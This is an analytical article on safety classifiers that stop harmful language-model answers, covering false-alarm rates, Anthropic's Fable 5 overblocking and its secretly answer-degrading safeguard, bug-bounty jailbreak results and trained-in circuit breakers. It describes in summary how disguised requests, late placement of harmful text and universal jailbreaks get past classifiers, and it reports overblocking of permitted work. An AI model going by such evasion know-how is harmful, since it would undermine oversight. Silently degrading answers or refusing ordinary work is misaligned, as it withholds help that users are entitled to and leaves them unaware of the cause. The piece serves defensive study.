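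Another approach is to raise the threshold as the answer grows. Suppose the operator wants no more than 0.1% of harmless answers to trigger an alarm, whatever their length. If false alarms on different stretches are independent, the chance of one can be about 0.02% per stretch in an answer of 5 stretches, but only 0.001% in an answer of 100. Since the system doesn't know how long an answer will be, it has to start with an ordinary threshold and raise it as the answer continues.

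This reduces late false alarms, but it also makes the classifier less likely to stop harmful text late in an answer. The synthesis route that triggers a stop at token 420 of the pesticide answer might get through if it began at token 9,000. The rule would also help anyone who deliberately put harmful material after a long harmless passage. Operators could set a separate threshold for each subject and raise it less for the most dangerous ones.

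A classifier that reads only a window of the most recent text can stay within the lengths it was trained on and avoid accumulating old details. But the window may leave out context that makes the new text harmful or harmless. In the burglary example, it might no longer include the question about the neighbour's travel dates. The classifier also still checks more windows as the answer grows, so the risk of a chance false alarm remains.

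HaloGuard scores longer answers in two windows, one at the beginning and one at the end, and uses the higher score where they overlap. This roughly doubles the length it can cover. Two windows of 2,048 tokens would still leave almost 2,000 tokens in the middle of a 6,000-token text unscored, unless the second window moves along as the model writes. Taking the higher score also gives each token in the overlap two chances to cause a false alarm.

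Training on long examples deals with unfamiliar length more directly. After this training, the attention probe missed 1.3% of long attacks, down from 87.9%, with false alarms at 1.17%, but training was 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues got similar overall accuracy from probes trained only on short prompts by changing how the probes combined scores.

Finally, the operator can send late alarms to a second, more capable classifier before stopping the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given only instructions, flagged just 0.7% of the long harmless prompts, but it missed 6.1% of the long attacks. A second check costs most on long conversations, because the second classifier has to read all the text that might have contributed to the alarm. If the operator shortens that text to save money, the second classifier may not see earlier details that would show whether the alarm was correct.

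## False alarms on harmless answers

A classifier can stop a harmless answer at any point, even the first word. Longer answers give it more chances to do so, but many false alarms are unrelated to length. Lenin and colleagues sort their guard's false alarms by cause because each cause needs different training data to correct it.

### What sets off a false alarm

A boundary false alarm occurs when the classifier stops a harmless answer about a dangerous subject. For example, a nurse may ask at what dose a common painkiller becomes toxic, and the answer gives the dose and explains when to begin treatment. A historian may ask about gas attacks in the First World War, or a security engineer may ask how a type of software flaw works so that they can fix it. Answers to such questions share much of their vocabulary with harmful answers, but differ in how specific the detail is, whether a reader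 could act on it, and what purpose it serves.

These differences are matters of degree. A policy might allow an answer to describe the symptoms of nerve-agent poisoning and how hospitals treat them, but forbid instructions for making the agent. Lenin and colleagues generated answers on dangerous subjects at several permitted levels of detail to teach the guard this distinction. These answers make up 38% of their first training corpus.

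A lexical false alarm occurs when a harmless answer uses a word that also has a harmful sense. Lenin and colleagues report alarms on "coke" in answers about the soft drink, "shoot" in answers about photography, and the phrase "kill the lights". If most training answers that contain "kill" describe violence, the word alone can raise the score. Only 7% of the answers in the first corpus responded to ordinary requests, which may have left the guard with few examples of innocent uses.

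A decision rule that counts high scores anywhere in the answer is especially prone to false alarms, because a photography lesson can use "shoot" many times.

A prompt-driven false alarm stops a harmless answer because of the question. Suppose someone asks how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products, and the model would decline and then explain what to do if someone has mixed the products by accident. If the question has already pushed the guard's score above the threshold, the system stops the answer at "I can't", and the user gets neither the full refusal nor the safety advice.

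In an intermediate HaloGuard, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens, and these were probably of this kind. The true share of such alarms may be higher, since a score that starts high needs only a slightly suspicious word later to cross the threshold. An operator can look for the problem by recording the token at which each false alarm occurs.

Some apparent false alarms are disagreements about the correct label. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors, both false alarms and misses, that an intermediate guard had made on benchmarks. They judged two-thirds to be real mistakes. In 19.4% of cases they thought the benchmark's label was wrong, and in 18.1% the benchmark followed a different policy from theirs. (Some errors fell into two groups.) The guard's own developers made these judgments, so they had a reason to blame the benchmarks, but the policy disagreements are a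 real difficulty because an answer that one operator permits may break another's rules.

### Why more safe examples can make a guard miss harm

Giving the guard more safe examples on dangerous subjects may reduce boundary false alarms, but it can also make the guard miss more unsafe answers. When Lenin and colleagues relabelled borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe ones, the guard's recall fell by 17 points.

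As a simplified example, suppose 600 training answers name a certain toxic ingredient, and half of them are unsafe. The name alone is then no evidence either way, so it adds 0 to the logit. The team decides that 200 of the unsafe answers are only borderline and relabels them as safe. Now 500 of the 600 are safe, so judging by the name alone, an answer has a 17% chance of being unsafe, which is a logit of about −1.6.

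After the relabelling, a first-aid answer that names the ingredient gets a lower score, which removes some false alarms. But the logit of a harmful answer that names it falls by the same amount. If the harmful instructions add 1 to the logit, the harmful answer's score falls from 73% to 35%, so a threshold of 70% no longer catches it.

This can happen even if every new label is correct. The classifier can easily learn from the ingredient's name, which appears in all 600 answers, but the difference between an explanation and a usable procedure is subtle. Pairing each safe answer with an unsafe one to the same prompt, as in the corrective corpus, makes the name useless as a clue.

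Adding safe answers to borderline questions doesn't remove false alarms caused by the prompt. The first corpus contained 264,059 answers to harmful prompts and 144,721 unsafe answers. If nearly all the unsafe answers followed harmful prompts, about 55% of the answers to those prompts were unsafe, compared with almost none of the others. Adding safe answers to other prompts doesn't change the 55%, so a harmful prompt is still strong evidence of a harmful answer.

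Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic generated their training examples from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules describing harmful and harmless content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes buying and purifying restricted chemicals, while the harmless list includes common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The researchers consider the harmless list essential for limiting unnecessary refusals, and they greatly expanded it, among other changes, after their first system refused too much.

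### Anthropic's refusal rates

Two Anthropic papers, published a year apart, report refusal rates for seven systems. The rates fall from 44% to less than 0.1%, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| System | Refusal rate | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype that outsiders attacked, January 2025 paper | About 44% | Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved system for the same weapons topics | About 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic refused |
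| Improved system for chemical weapons only | 0.38 points | Rise in refusals over the unguarded model, on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
| Input and output classifiers, January 2026 paper | 0.073% | Production queries refused |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | Production queries refused |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | Production queries refused |
| Probe with text classifier | 0.050% | Production queries flagged in the shadow deployment |

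Sharma and colleagues designed the prototype and set its thresholds to resist attacks, with little regard for false alarms. It refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes its success against attackers less impressive, because a system that refuses so much will block many attacks as well. The improved system refused about one twenty-fifth as much and let through fewer attacks from a sample of the prompts that outsiders had used against the prototype. Reducing false alarms therefore didn't require missing more attacks, although the attackers had not designed those prompts to beat the improved system.

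The 0.38-point rise is about 19 of the 5,000 conversations, so another random sample could easily have given 0.25 or 0.5. The figure is also an average over all subjects, and Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions. When setting thresholds, they had allowed false alarms to rise by up to half a percentage point on longer WildChat conversations and by up to five points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models often refuse.

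Cunningham and colleagues describe their final system's 0.05% refusal rate as significantly lower than the earlier 0.38%. However, the newer figure is a share of queries, and one conversation can contain many. If a conversation has eight queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is about 0.4%. Refusals probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower that chance. Even so, much of the apparent improvement could come from counting differently.

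The older design's 0.073% is a better comparison because Cunningham and colleagues also measured it per query. The drop from 0.073% to 0.050% is about a third, but even these two systems guarded different Claude models, so their traffic may have differed. For the same reason, the cascade's 0.036% doesn't prove that adding a probe increased false alarms. None of the four figures separates correct stops from mistaken ones.

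HaloGuard flagged a much larger share of harmless answers on public benchmarks, 14.3% overall. Benchmarks contain many more answers near a policy boundary than ordinary traffic does. The rate ranged from 0% on HarmBench to 27.0% on Aegis 2.0, with 4.9% on WildGuardTest and about 18% on SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. Corrective training had lowered the Aegis rate only slightly, from 27.7%. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the answers it was measured on.

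### Ten harmful exchanges in a million

Even a very low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than correct stops. Suppose a chatbot handles a million exchanges, ten of them harmful, and the classifier catches all ten. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it also stops about 500 harmless answers, so only about 2% of its stops are correct.

Better detection can't raise that percentage, because the classifier already catches every harmful exchange. For half of the stops to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.001%, one fiftieth of its original value.

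The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common harmful answers are, as the multilingual version of HaloGuard shows. On its benchmark, where 16.6% of answers are harmful, it missed 7.5% of the harmful answers and raised false alarms on 6.1% of the harmless ones. It caught about 4,460 harmful answers and raised 1,482 false alarms, so three in four alarms were correct. At the same rates, the chatbot with ten harmful exchanges in a million would have about nine correct stops and 61,000 false alarms per million exchanges.

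An operator should accept 500 false alarms to stop ten harmful answers if one harmful answer does more than 50 times as much damage as interrupting a harmless one. This is easily true of detailed help with a biological weapon but not of a crude joke.

The 500 false alarms also won't be spread evenly across users. Suppose 1% of the exchanges are about chemistry, and these account for 400 of the false alarms. Although the average false-alarm rate is 0.05%, the rate would be 4% for chemistry users and about 0.01% for everyone else.

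### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners because of its abilities in fields such as hacking. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer cybersecurity and biology queries in place of Fable 5.

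Anthropic said in its launch statement that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. On average, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Users received a notice whenever Opus 4.8 took over, and Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal from Fable.

The 5% figure is a hundred times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported, but it measures sessions rather than queries. If each session contained 20 queries, a fallback rate of 0.25% per query, still five times the earlier rate, would affect about 5% of sessions. The newer classifiers also covered more subjects, and the 5% includes requests that Anthropic intended to block.

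Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its release triggered a downgrade to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question received a normal answer. The Italian technology site IlSoftware.it reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz said standard cancer terminology had triggered the safeguards. The site also mentions speculation that the system was judging users' past conversations and profiles as well as their prompts, but gives no confirmation from Anthropic.

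These complaints and the 5% figure could both be accurate, although IlSoftware.it presents the complaints as evidence against the figure. Suppose 3% of sessions involve biology or chemistry and 90% of those include a fallback, compared with 1% of all other sessions. The overall rate would be only 3.7%, but a biologist would encounter a fallback in almost every session.

Anthropic had arranged for most biology and chemistry requests to fall back. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), the company says it knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false alarms but thought delaying the whole model by weeks or months would be worse. A question about protein could therefore trigger a fallback even if the classifier worked as intended.

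The company gives two examples of why it found a narrower rule hard to write. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with either kind of work can resemble a request from someone who wants the pathogen or toxin itself.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls its deliberate overblocking a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. This is like setting the threshold at a 20% probability of harm instead of 70%. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model. Anthropic argues that the margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the threshold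 reaches only material that is probably harmless.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic said on page 13 of the system card that another safeguard would reduce the quality of answers to requests that appeared to be aimed at developing frontier language models, without notifying users. Understanding AI reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert called the announcement "appalling" and that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile".

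A hidden false alarm is harder to correct than a visible one. A student working on a harmless machine-learning project would have received a worse answer without knowing a safeguard had caused it, so they would have had no reason to report a mistake or try another model. Critics also worried that academics would be unable to measure the model's abilities properly, because they couldn't tell when Anthropic had weakened an answer.

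Anthropic reversed the decision late on 10 June, the day after the launch. Requests that triggered this safeguard would now go openly to Opus 4.8, as with the other safeguards. In a statement to WIRED, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company apologized and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. The restriction still applies to a narrow set of tasks, including distributed training and the design of machine-learning chips, and Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it.

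### Blocks on the question and blocks on the answer

Only some of the Fable 5 blocks were circuit-breaker stops. Anthropic describes the launch classifiers mainly as detecting requests, but later said they also detect harmful outputs. The hidden safeguard also targeted requests, but it weakened the answer instead of stopping it. Anthropic's billing rules distinguish blocks before Claude starts responding from those after, so both occur, but its statements don't give the number of each.

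The broad block on biology probably acted mostly on questions, because the subject is usually clear before the model writes anything. That would explain why "What is protein?" could trigger a fallback even though no ordinary answer to it would be dangerous. However, neither that report nor Unutmaz's complaint shows whether the block came before or during the answer.

Something other than the user's latest message may cause a false alarm. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory. Outsiders can also deliberately trigger false alarms to stop other people from using a model.

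A false alarm can affect later answers too, because in Anthropic's apps the conversation stays on the substitute model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a block then pauses the conversation and lets them choose what to do.

### Changes after the launch

The first major change made the cybersecurity classifier stricter. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it could not check nationalities in real time. It said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

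Fable 5 returned on 1 July with this classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. To close a gap it considered minor, the company accepted more false alarms for programmers who had no connection with the original report.

Anthropic made its biology classifier more permissive in August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and then retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%.

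Anthropic expected the greatest benefit for everyday health questions, such as interpreting lab results, and for education and clinical work. It checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and sensitive research material, but the announcement doesn't include miss rates for the old and new classifiers. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the 85% improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from allowing more material through.

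By then, flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also uses a probe followed by a second model, but its safeguards are more permissive. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, biology questions to Opus 5 don't fall back, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field, and cybersecurity fallbacks are less common than on Fable 5. The same harmless question can therefore be blocked on one model and answered normally by a less capable one.

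When Anthropic released more models on 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) again reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, a figure that probably refers to the August update. Some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic had lost some goodwill over the false alarms by then. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

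By September, Anthropic counted biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. It still sent a large fraction of requests about virology, toxicology and drug design to another model, and advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. Both can be true because Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on content outside the scope of its rules, and that scope deliberately includes research with both helpful and harmful uses. A toxicologist with a harmless question may therefore lose access to the stronger model without adding to the false-positive rate.

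## Harmful answers that are missed or stopped too late

When Anthropic made its biology classifier more permissive in August, it reported far fewer interruptions but gave no figures on whether the classifier also missed more harmful answers. Misses are harder to count than false alarms, which users may complain about, because someone who gets a harmful answer has a reason not to report it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from tests in which developers attack their own classifiers or pay others to do so.

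### Late stops and leaks

A classifier can detect a harmful answer and still stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues cut answers at the token where their classifier fired, graded the text up to that point, and counted 117 of the shortened answers as harmful. A benchmark that treats every alarm as a success would have counted all 117 as successes.

Short leaks matter less for the long technical projects that Sharma and colleagues focus on, in which an untrained person needs reliable, detailed answers to many separate questions. In a 2025 report, Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards are weaker against threats that require only a little guidance, which it considered less likely than the threats it had focused on. Anthropic was describing its safeguards in general, but the same weakness applies to leaks, because they are usually short.

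The software around the classifier can make a leak much longer. Sharma and colleagues found a deployment fault when outsiders attacked their prototype. It let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. In the pesticide example, that could increase the leak from 20 tokens to 148, or about three quarters of the synthesis route.

The classifier had flagged the harmful content, so a test of the classifier alone would not have revealed the fault. An operator can find such a fault only by attacking the complete system and counting the tokens that reach the user after each flag. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues recommend testing the deployment software as well as the classifier.

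Another fault kept Anthropic's biology classifiers from blocking anything on its contractors' platforms for eleven months. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a setting intended for internal use had kept both blocking and alert logging switched off since May 2025. About 50,000 contractors used these platforms to rate answers from Anthropic's models, and nearly 133 million exchanges took place without this protection.

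Anthropic had no record of alerts, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 search all the old exchanges. The model flagged 1,197, or about nine in every million. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attack exercises. Reviewers read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations that could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose, but no clearly worrying misuse. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the reviewers did not see any exchanges that Sonnet 5 had failed to flag.

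Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered faults of this kind had become more likely. Clubic reports that Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from very low to low but not negligible. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic discloses such failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps, and that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards.

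### Why classifiers miss harmful answers

Some misses happen because the classifier lacks information. For example, an output classifier that sees the answer without the prompt can miss disguised harmful content that is recognizable only when the two are read together. Training the classifier on more answers won't help with such misses.

However, Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguised answers are intelligible without the prompt. An output classifier that misses one of these has enough text to detect it but hasn't learned to interpret it. More varied training can help. Sharma and colleagues rewrote their training examples in many ways, including translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, and found that adding more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection.

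They then tested their improved chemical-weapons system on 5,681 attempted jailbreaks built with techniques they had kept out of the rewriting. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to below 5%, which still allows for up to about 280 successes. An incomplete answer could count as a success, since the grading required only a quarter of the topics an unguarded model would cover, including at least two harmful ones. No single technique got answers to all ten test questions.

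A harmless opening can also mislead a classifier. In the first HaloGuard corpus, Lenin and colleagues classed 33,431 answers as mixed, meaning that the model partly refused and partly complied. Only 3,122 unsafe answers in the whole corpus began with any harmless text, so harm followed a harmless opening in fewer than one in ten of the mixed answers. A guard trained on this corpus could learn that when an answer opens with a refusal, the rest is usually safe. The corrective corpus contains many more examples of harm after a harmless opening, which occurs in about half of its unsafe answers.

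In a very long answer, the harmful passage may fall outside the text the classifier reads. HaloGuard reads windows at the start and end of an answer, which reduces this risk but can leave the middle unread.

Lenin and colleagues exclude tool calls, actions and retrieved documents from HaloGuard's task, except where their text appears in the answer. So if a model sends a harmful command directly to another program, HaloGuard doesn't score it. An operator whose model can take actions needs another monitor for them.

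The decision rule can also miss harmful answers even when the scores are correct. HaloGuard's multilingual version, for example, can't stop a harmful answer of one or two tokens, however high it scores them.

The same version also does much worse in some languages than others. It missed 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English. Its average miss rate across all 17 languages was 7.5%, which greatly understates the rate in Hindi.

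Lowering the threshold for Hindi would catch more harmful answers but add to the guard's false alarms, which are already common. Its Hindi F1 score of 64.2, combined with the miss rate, implies that only about 55% of its alarms were correct. Changing the threshold can't make the guard better at separating harmful from harmless answers, which it does worse in Hindi. A likely cause is that its small underlying language model is weaker in Hindi than in English. Better Hindi training data might help, but the test doesn't show how much.

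### How disguise affects the model's answers

A disguise that gets past the classifier may also make the answer worse. The guarded model has to work out the hidden request, solve the problem and write the solution in an unusual form, and it can make mistakes at each stage.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy. The model answered questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, reasoning through each one before choosing. It got 74.2% right in ordinary text, 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

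Errors at this rate are a serious obstacle for someone without training, who usually can't tell which answers are wrong. But the large difference between the two attacks worries Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less. The test also left out disguises that only make sense alongside the prompt, which are the hardest for an output classifier to detect. A multiple-choice test also measures only imperfectly how well a model can write long, disguised technical instructions.

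### Paid attacks on Anthropic's prototype

Sharma and colleagues tested their prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find faults. With the security company HackerOne, they chose 405 people from 800 applicants, including academics, experienced attackers of language models and newcomers. They estimate that 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and encountered the classifiers at least three times.

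Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for one strategy that would get answers to all of them. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered, and the programme paid out $95,000 in total.

A language model graded each answer against a list of key points taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. To pass, an answer needed at least half the unguarded model's average score. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's full level of detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions. The best participant reached six by combining several reports.

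Results varied widely between questions. More than 30 reports passed for the easiest question, but only four for the hardest. The same classifier could therefore appear much stronger or weaker if tested with different questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need to answer.

In the most successful reports, participants mostly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it seemed harmless, while others obtained very long answers that gained points by covering many topics. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers would be much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. They also found that the grader had trouble distinguishing general knowledge from usable instructions, so it could have scored answers too high or too low.

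Some of the rules favoured the attackers. Participants received a description of the system, and for most of the programme they could revise a report after learning which answers had passed. A real attacker without technical knowledge would not get this feedback. However, participants were paid even for answers with only half the detail, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack. They also faced a prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, a rate few operators would accept.

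The paper's claim of more than 3,000 hours of attacks is based on the lower end of an estimate with a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into periods of fixed length and counted each period in which a participant used the system. With ten-minute periods, for example, two queries 50 minutes apart would count as 20 minutes of work.

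They then calibrated the totals against the hours that participants reported in paid surveys, and warn that this may have made the estimate too high. Even an exact total would be only a rough measure of how hard people had tried, because it would combine the hours of experts and beginners.

Sharma and colleagues also used a simple model to estimate how partial success would affect a project with many steps. Based on the best participant's result, they assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and partial information otherwise. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step of a ten-step project is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

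This calculation treats the steps as independent, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The true chance could be much higher than 0.6%, because a strategy that works on one question may well work on the next. This is why universal jailbreaks are dangerous.

### Tests of four later systems

In their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues ran similar tests on the four systems, using eight target questions. To pass, an answer again needed at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got passing answers to more than five of the questions. Because some systems were tested more than others, they divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries that attackers sent.

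| System | Serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 0.01871 | 53,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.00885 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.00878 | 114,000 |
| Probe with text classifier | 0.00505 | 198,000 |

These figures are not miss rates. They exclude an attack that gets detailed answers to five of the eight questions. The number of queries also depends on how participants work, since someone who sends hundreds of slight variations on a failed idea lowers the rate without making the system safer.

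Each rate is based on few vulnerabilities. Attackers found 13 in the older pair of classifiers, two in the exchange classifier and five in the cascade. If the exchange classifier were no better than the older pair, it would still have two or fewer of their 15 combined vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. The last rate in the table matches a single vulnerability in 198,000 queries, and finding a second in a test of that size would double it.

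The tests also used different models. The older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this much affected the comparison between the pair and the exchange classifier, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. They also changed the payments and the questions for the cascade's test.

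The time attackers needed is some further evidence. Four attacks on the older pair got at least half the detail on all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one. Only one attack did this against the exchange classifier. It took 100 hours, but one attack is not enough to estimate a typical time. In the cascade, attackers took 33 hours on average to find each serious vulnerability, even though they found them at almost the same rate per query as in the exchange classifier.

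No participant in the cascade's bounty programme found one strategy that made the system answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The rate of 0.00878 covers only the bounty programme. A low rate among paid volunteers is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would withstand a skilled and determined attacker.

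In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, which combines a probe with a text classifier. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got answers to all eight questions that were about as detailed as an unguarded model's. The five attacks that succeeded on all eight questions against the two earlier systems needed only half that detail, so a similar success against the final system would not contradict the finding of no universal jailbreak. Anthropic describes the final system's rate of successful attacks as the lowest of any approach it had tested.

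Any such result also becomes less informative as attackers develop new methods. Lenin and colleagues repeat their attacks on HaloGuard every week, with both its input and output guards running. They trace each successful attack to the guard that should have stopped it, so they know which one to retrain.

### Anthropic's check after the answer

Besides real-time classifiers, Anthropic relies on access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, which looks for misuse without interrupting the conversation. In October 2026, the company described a form of monitoring called self-assessment, in which Claude evaluates a conversation immediately after answering.

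Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Claude writes a short assessment hidden from users. It can include the reason for a flag, the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused the request. The system has run since June on a large share of Claude's traffic, and Anthropic has made it available on every model since Claude Fable 5.

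On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The reported false-positive rate was 1%. The detection rates measure agreement with the more expensive classifier, so harmful conversations that both missed aren't counted as misses, and self-assessment's true detection rate could be lower.

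A false-positive rate of 1% would be high for a system that stops answers, because it would mean interrupting 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of traffic, or 500 in a million, although the two percentages may not be measured in the same unit. Anthropic can accept more false alarms from self-assessment because they don't interrupt anyone, and the priority levels can help investigators decide which cases to read first.

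Self-assessment is also easier than a circuit-breaker classifier's task in one respect, because Claude can judge the complete answer. If the user disguised the request, Claude has also already had to interpret it to answer.

A prompt that misled Claude while it was answering might mislead it again during the assessment. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the system can miss harmful activity, especially when users try to get around its safeguards.

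The main disadvantage of self-assessment is that Claude assesses an answer only after the user has all of it. Self-assessment can't block the answer or take it back, so Anthropic still depends on its real-time classifiers for that. Anthropic can retain a flagged conversation for investigation under its data policies, which could help it find attacks that the real-time classifiers missed. The detection rates that Business Today reports don't show how often it finds such attacks, because a real-time classifier may have already stopped some of the flagged conversations.

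## Circuit breakers trained into the model itself

Representation rerouting changes the model itself so that it can no longer finish a harmful answer, whereas classifiers and after-the-fact checks like Anthropic's self-assessment judge what an unchanged model writes. It does not compare a score with a threshold while the model is answering. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, June 2024) introduced the method and is the source of the name it shares with circuit-breaker classifiers.

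People can ask for a synthesis route in many ways, but the model has to represent the route in its activations to write it. Zou and colleagues therefore trained on harmful answers instead of examples of attacks. If training disrupts the activations that produce those answers, it shouldn't matter much which prompt was used.

### Two sets of examples and two losses

The training uses a set of harmful examples and a set of examples of behavior to preserve. An uncensored language model wrote short harmful requests and answers for the first set, and the team removed any that closely resembled the test questions. The second set contains ordinary conversations and XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound harmful. Llama 3 already refused many harmful requests, so the team added examples of refusals to preserve that behavior.

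Llama 3's refusals also made it hard to produce the harmful activations that the training was meant to disrupt, so the team deleted the request from some harmful examples and kept only the answer. In a test, this step lowered the average success rate of attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

The team keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a low-rank adapter, which represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two much smaller tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. This limits how far the model can drift from its original behaviour.

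At each step, the original and modified models process the same text, and the training compares their activations at chosen layers. A list of activations can be treated as an arrow with a length and a direction. If h is the original model's list and h′ the modified model's, the loss on a harmful example is

L_harm = max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where cos(h, h′) is 1 if the two arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With only two activations, suppose h is (3, 4). If h′ is (5, 0), the loss is 0.6. If h′ is (4, −3), it is 0, and the modified model has lost the original direction entirely. The maximum stops the training from pushing the arrows any further apart than a right angle.

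The loss on a preserved example is the distance between the two arrows:

L_keep = ‖h − h′‖₂.

If h is (3, 4) and h′ is (3, 5), this loss is 1, and it falls to 0 only when the activations are identical. The total loss at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T)·L_harm + α(t/2T)·L_keep,

where α sets the overall strength. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, α was 10 and T was 150. The weight on the harmful examples therefore fell from about 10 to 5, while the weight on the preserved examples rose from almost 0 to 5. Early steps mostly disrupt harmful activations, and later steps put more weight on keeping everything else intact. The whole process took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

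### What the user sees when it acts

The adapter is active at every token, so there is no separate decision about when to intervene. On harmless text, the model's activations stay close to the original ones and it writes much as before. When the text is harmful, the activations point in an unrelated direction, and the later layers can't turn them into a sensible next word. In the pesticide answer, the paragraphs on gloves and storage should read normally, and the text should break down around token 401.

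Ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, as Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *HARC*. A model that has started to comply tends to continue. Rerouting can still work at that point because Zou and colleagues trained it on the harmful text itself. When they gave the model the opening of a compliant answer to continue, the original Llama 3 produced harmful content in 84.9% of cases and the rerouted version in 3.3%.

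Chua and colleagues found evidence that a model's activations can indicate harm while it is writing an answer, even when they didn't while it was reading a disguised prompt. The signal was much weaker for one type of disguise. The finding supports methods that keep acting or checking throughout generation.

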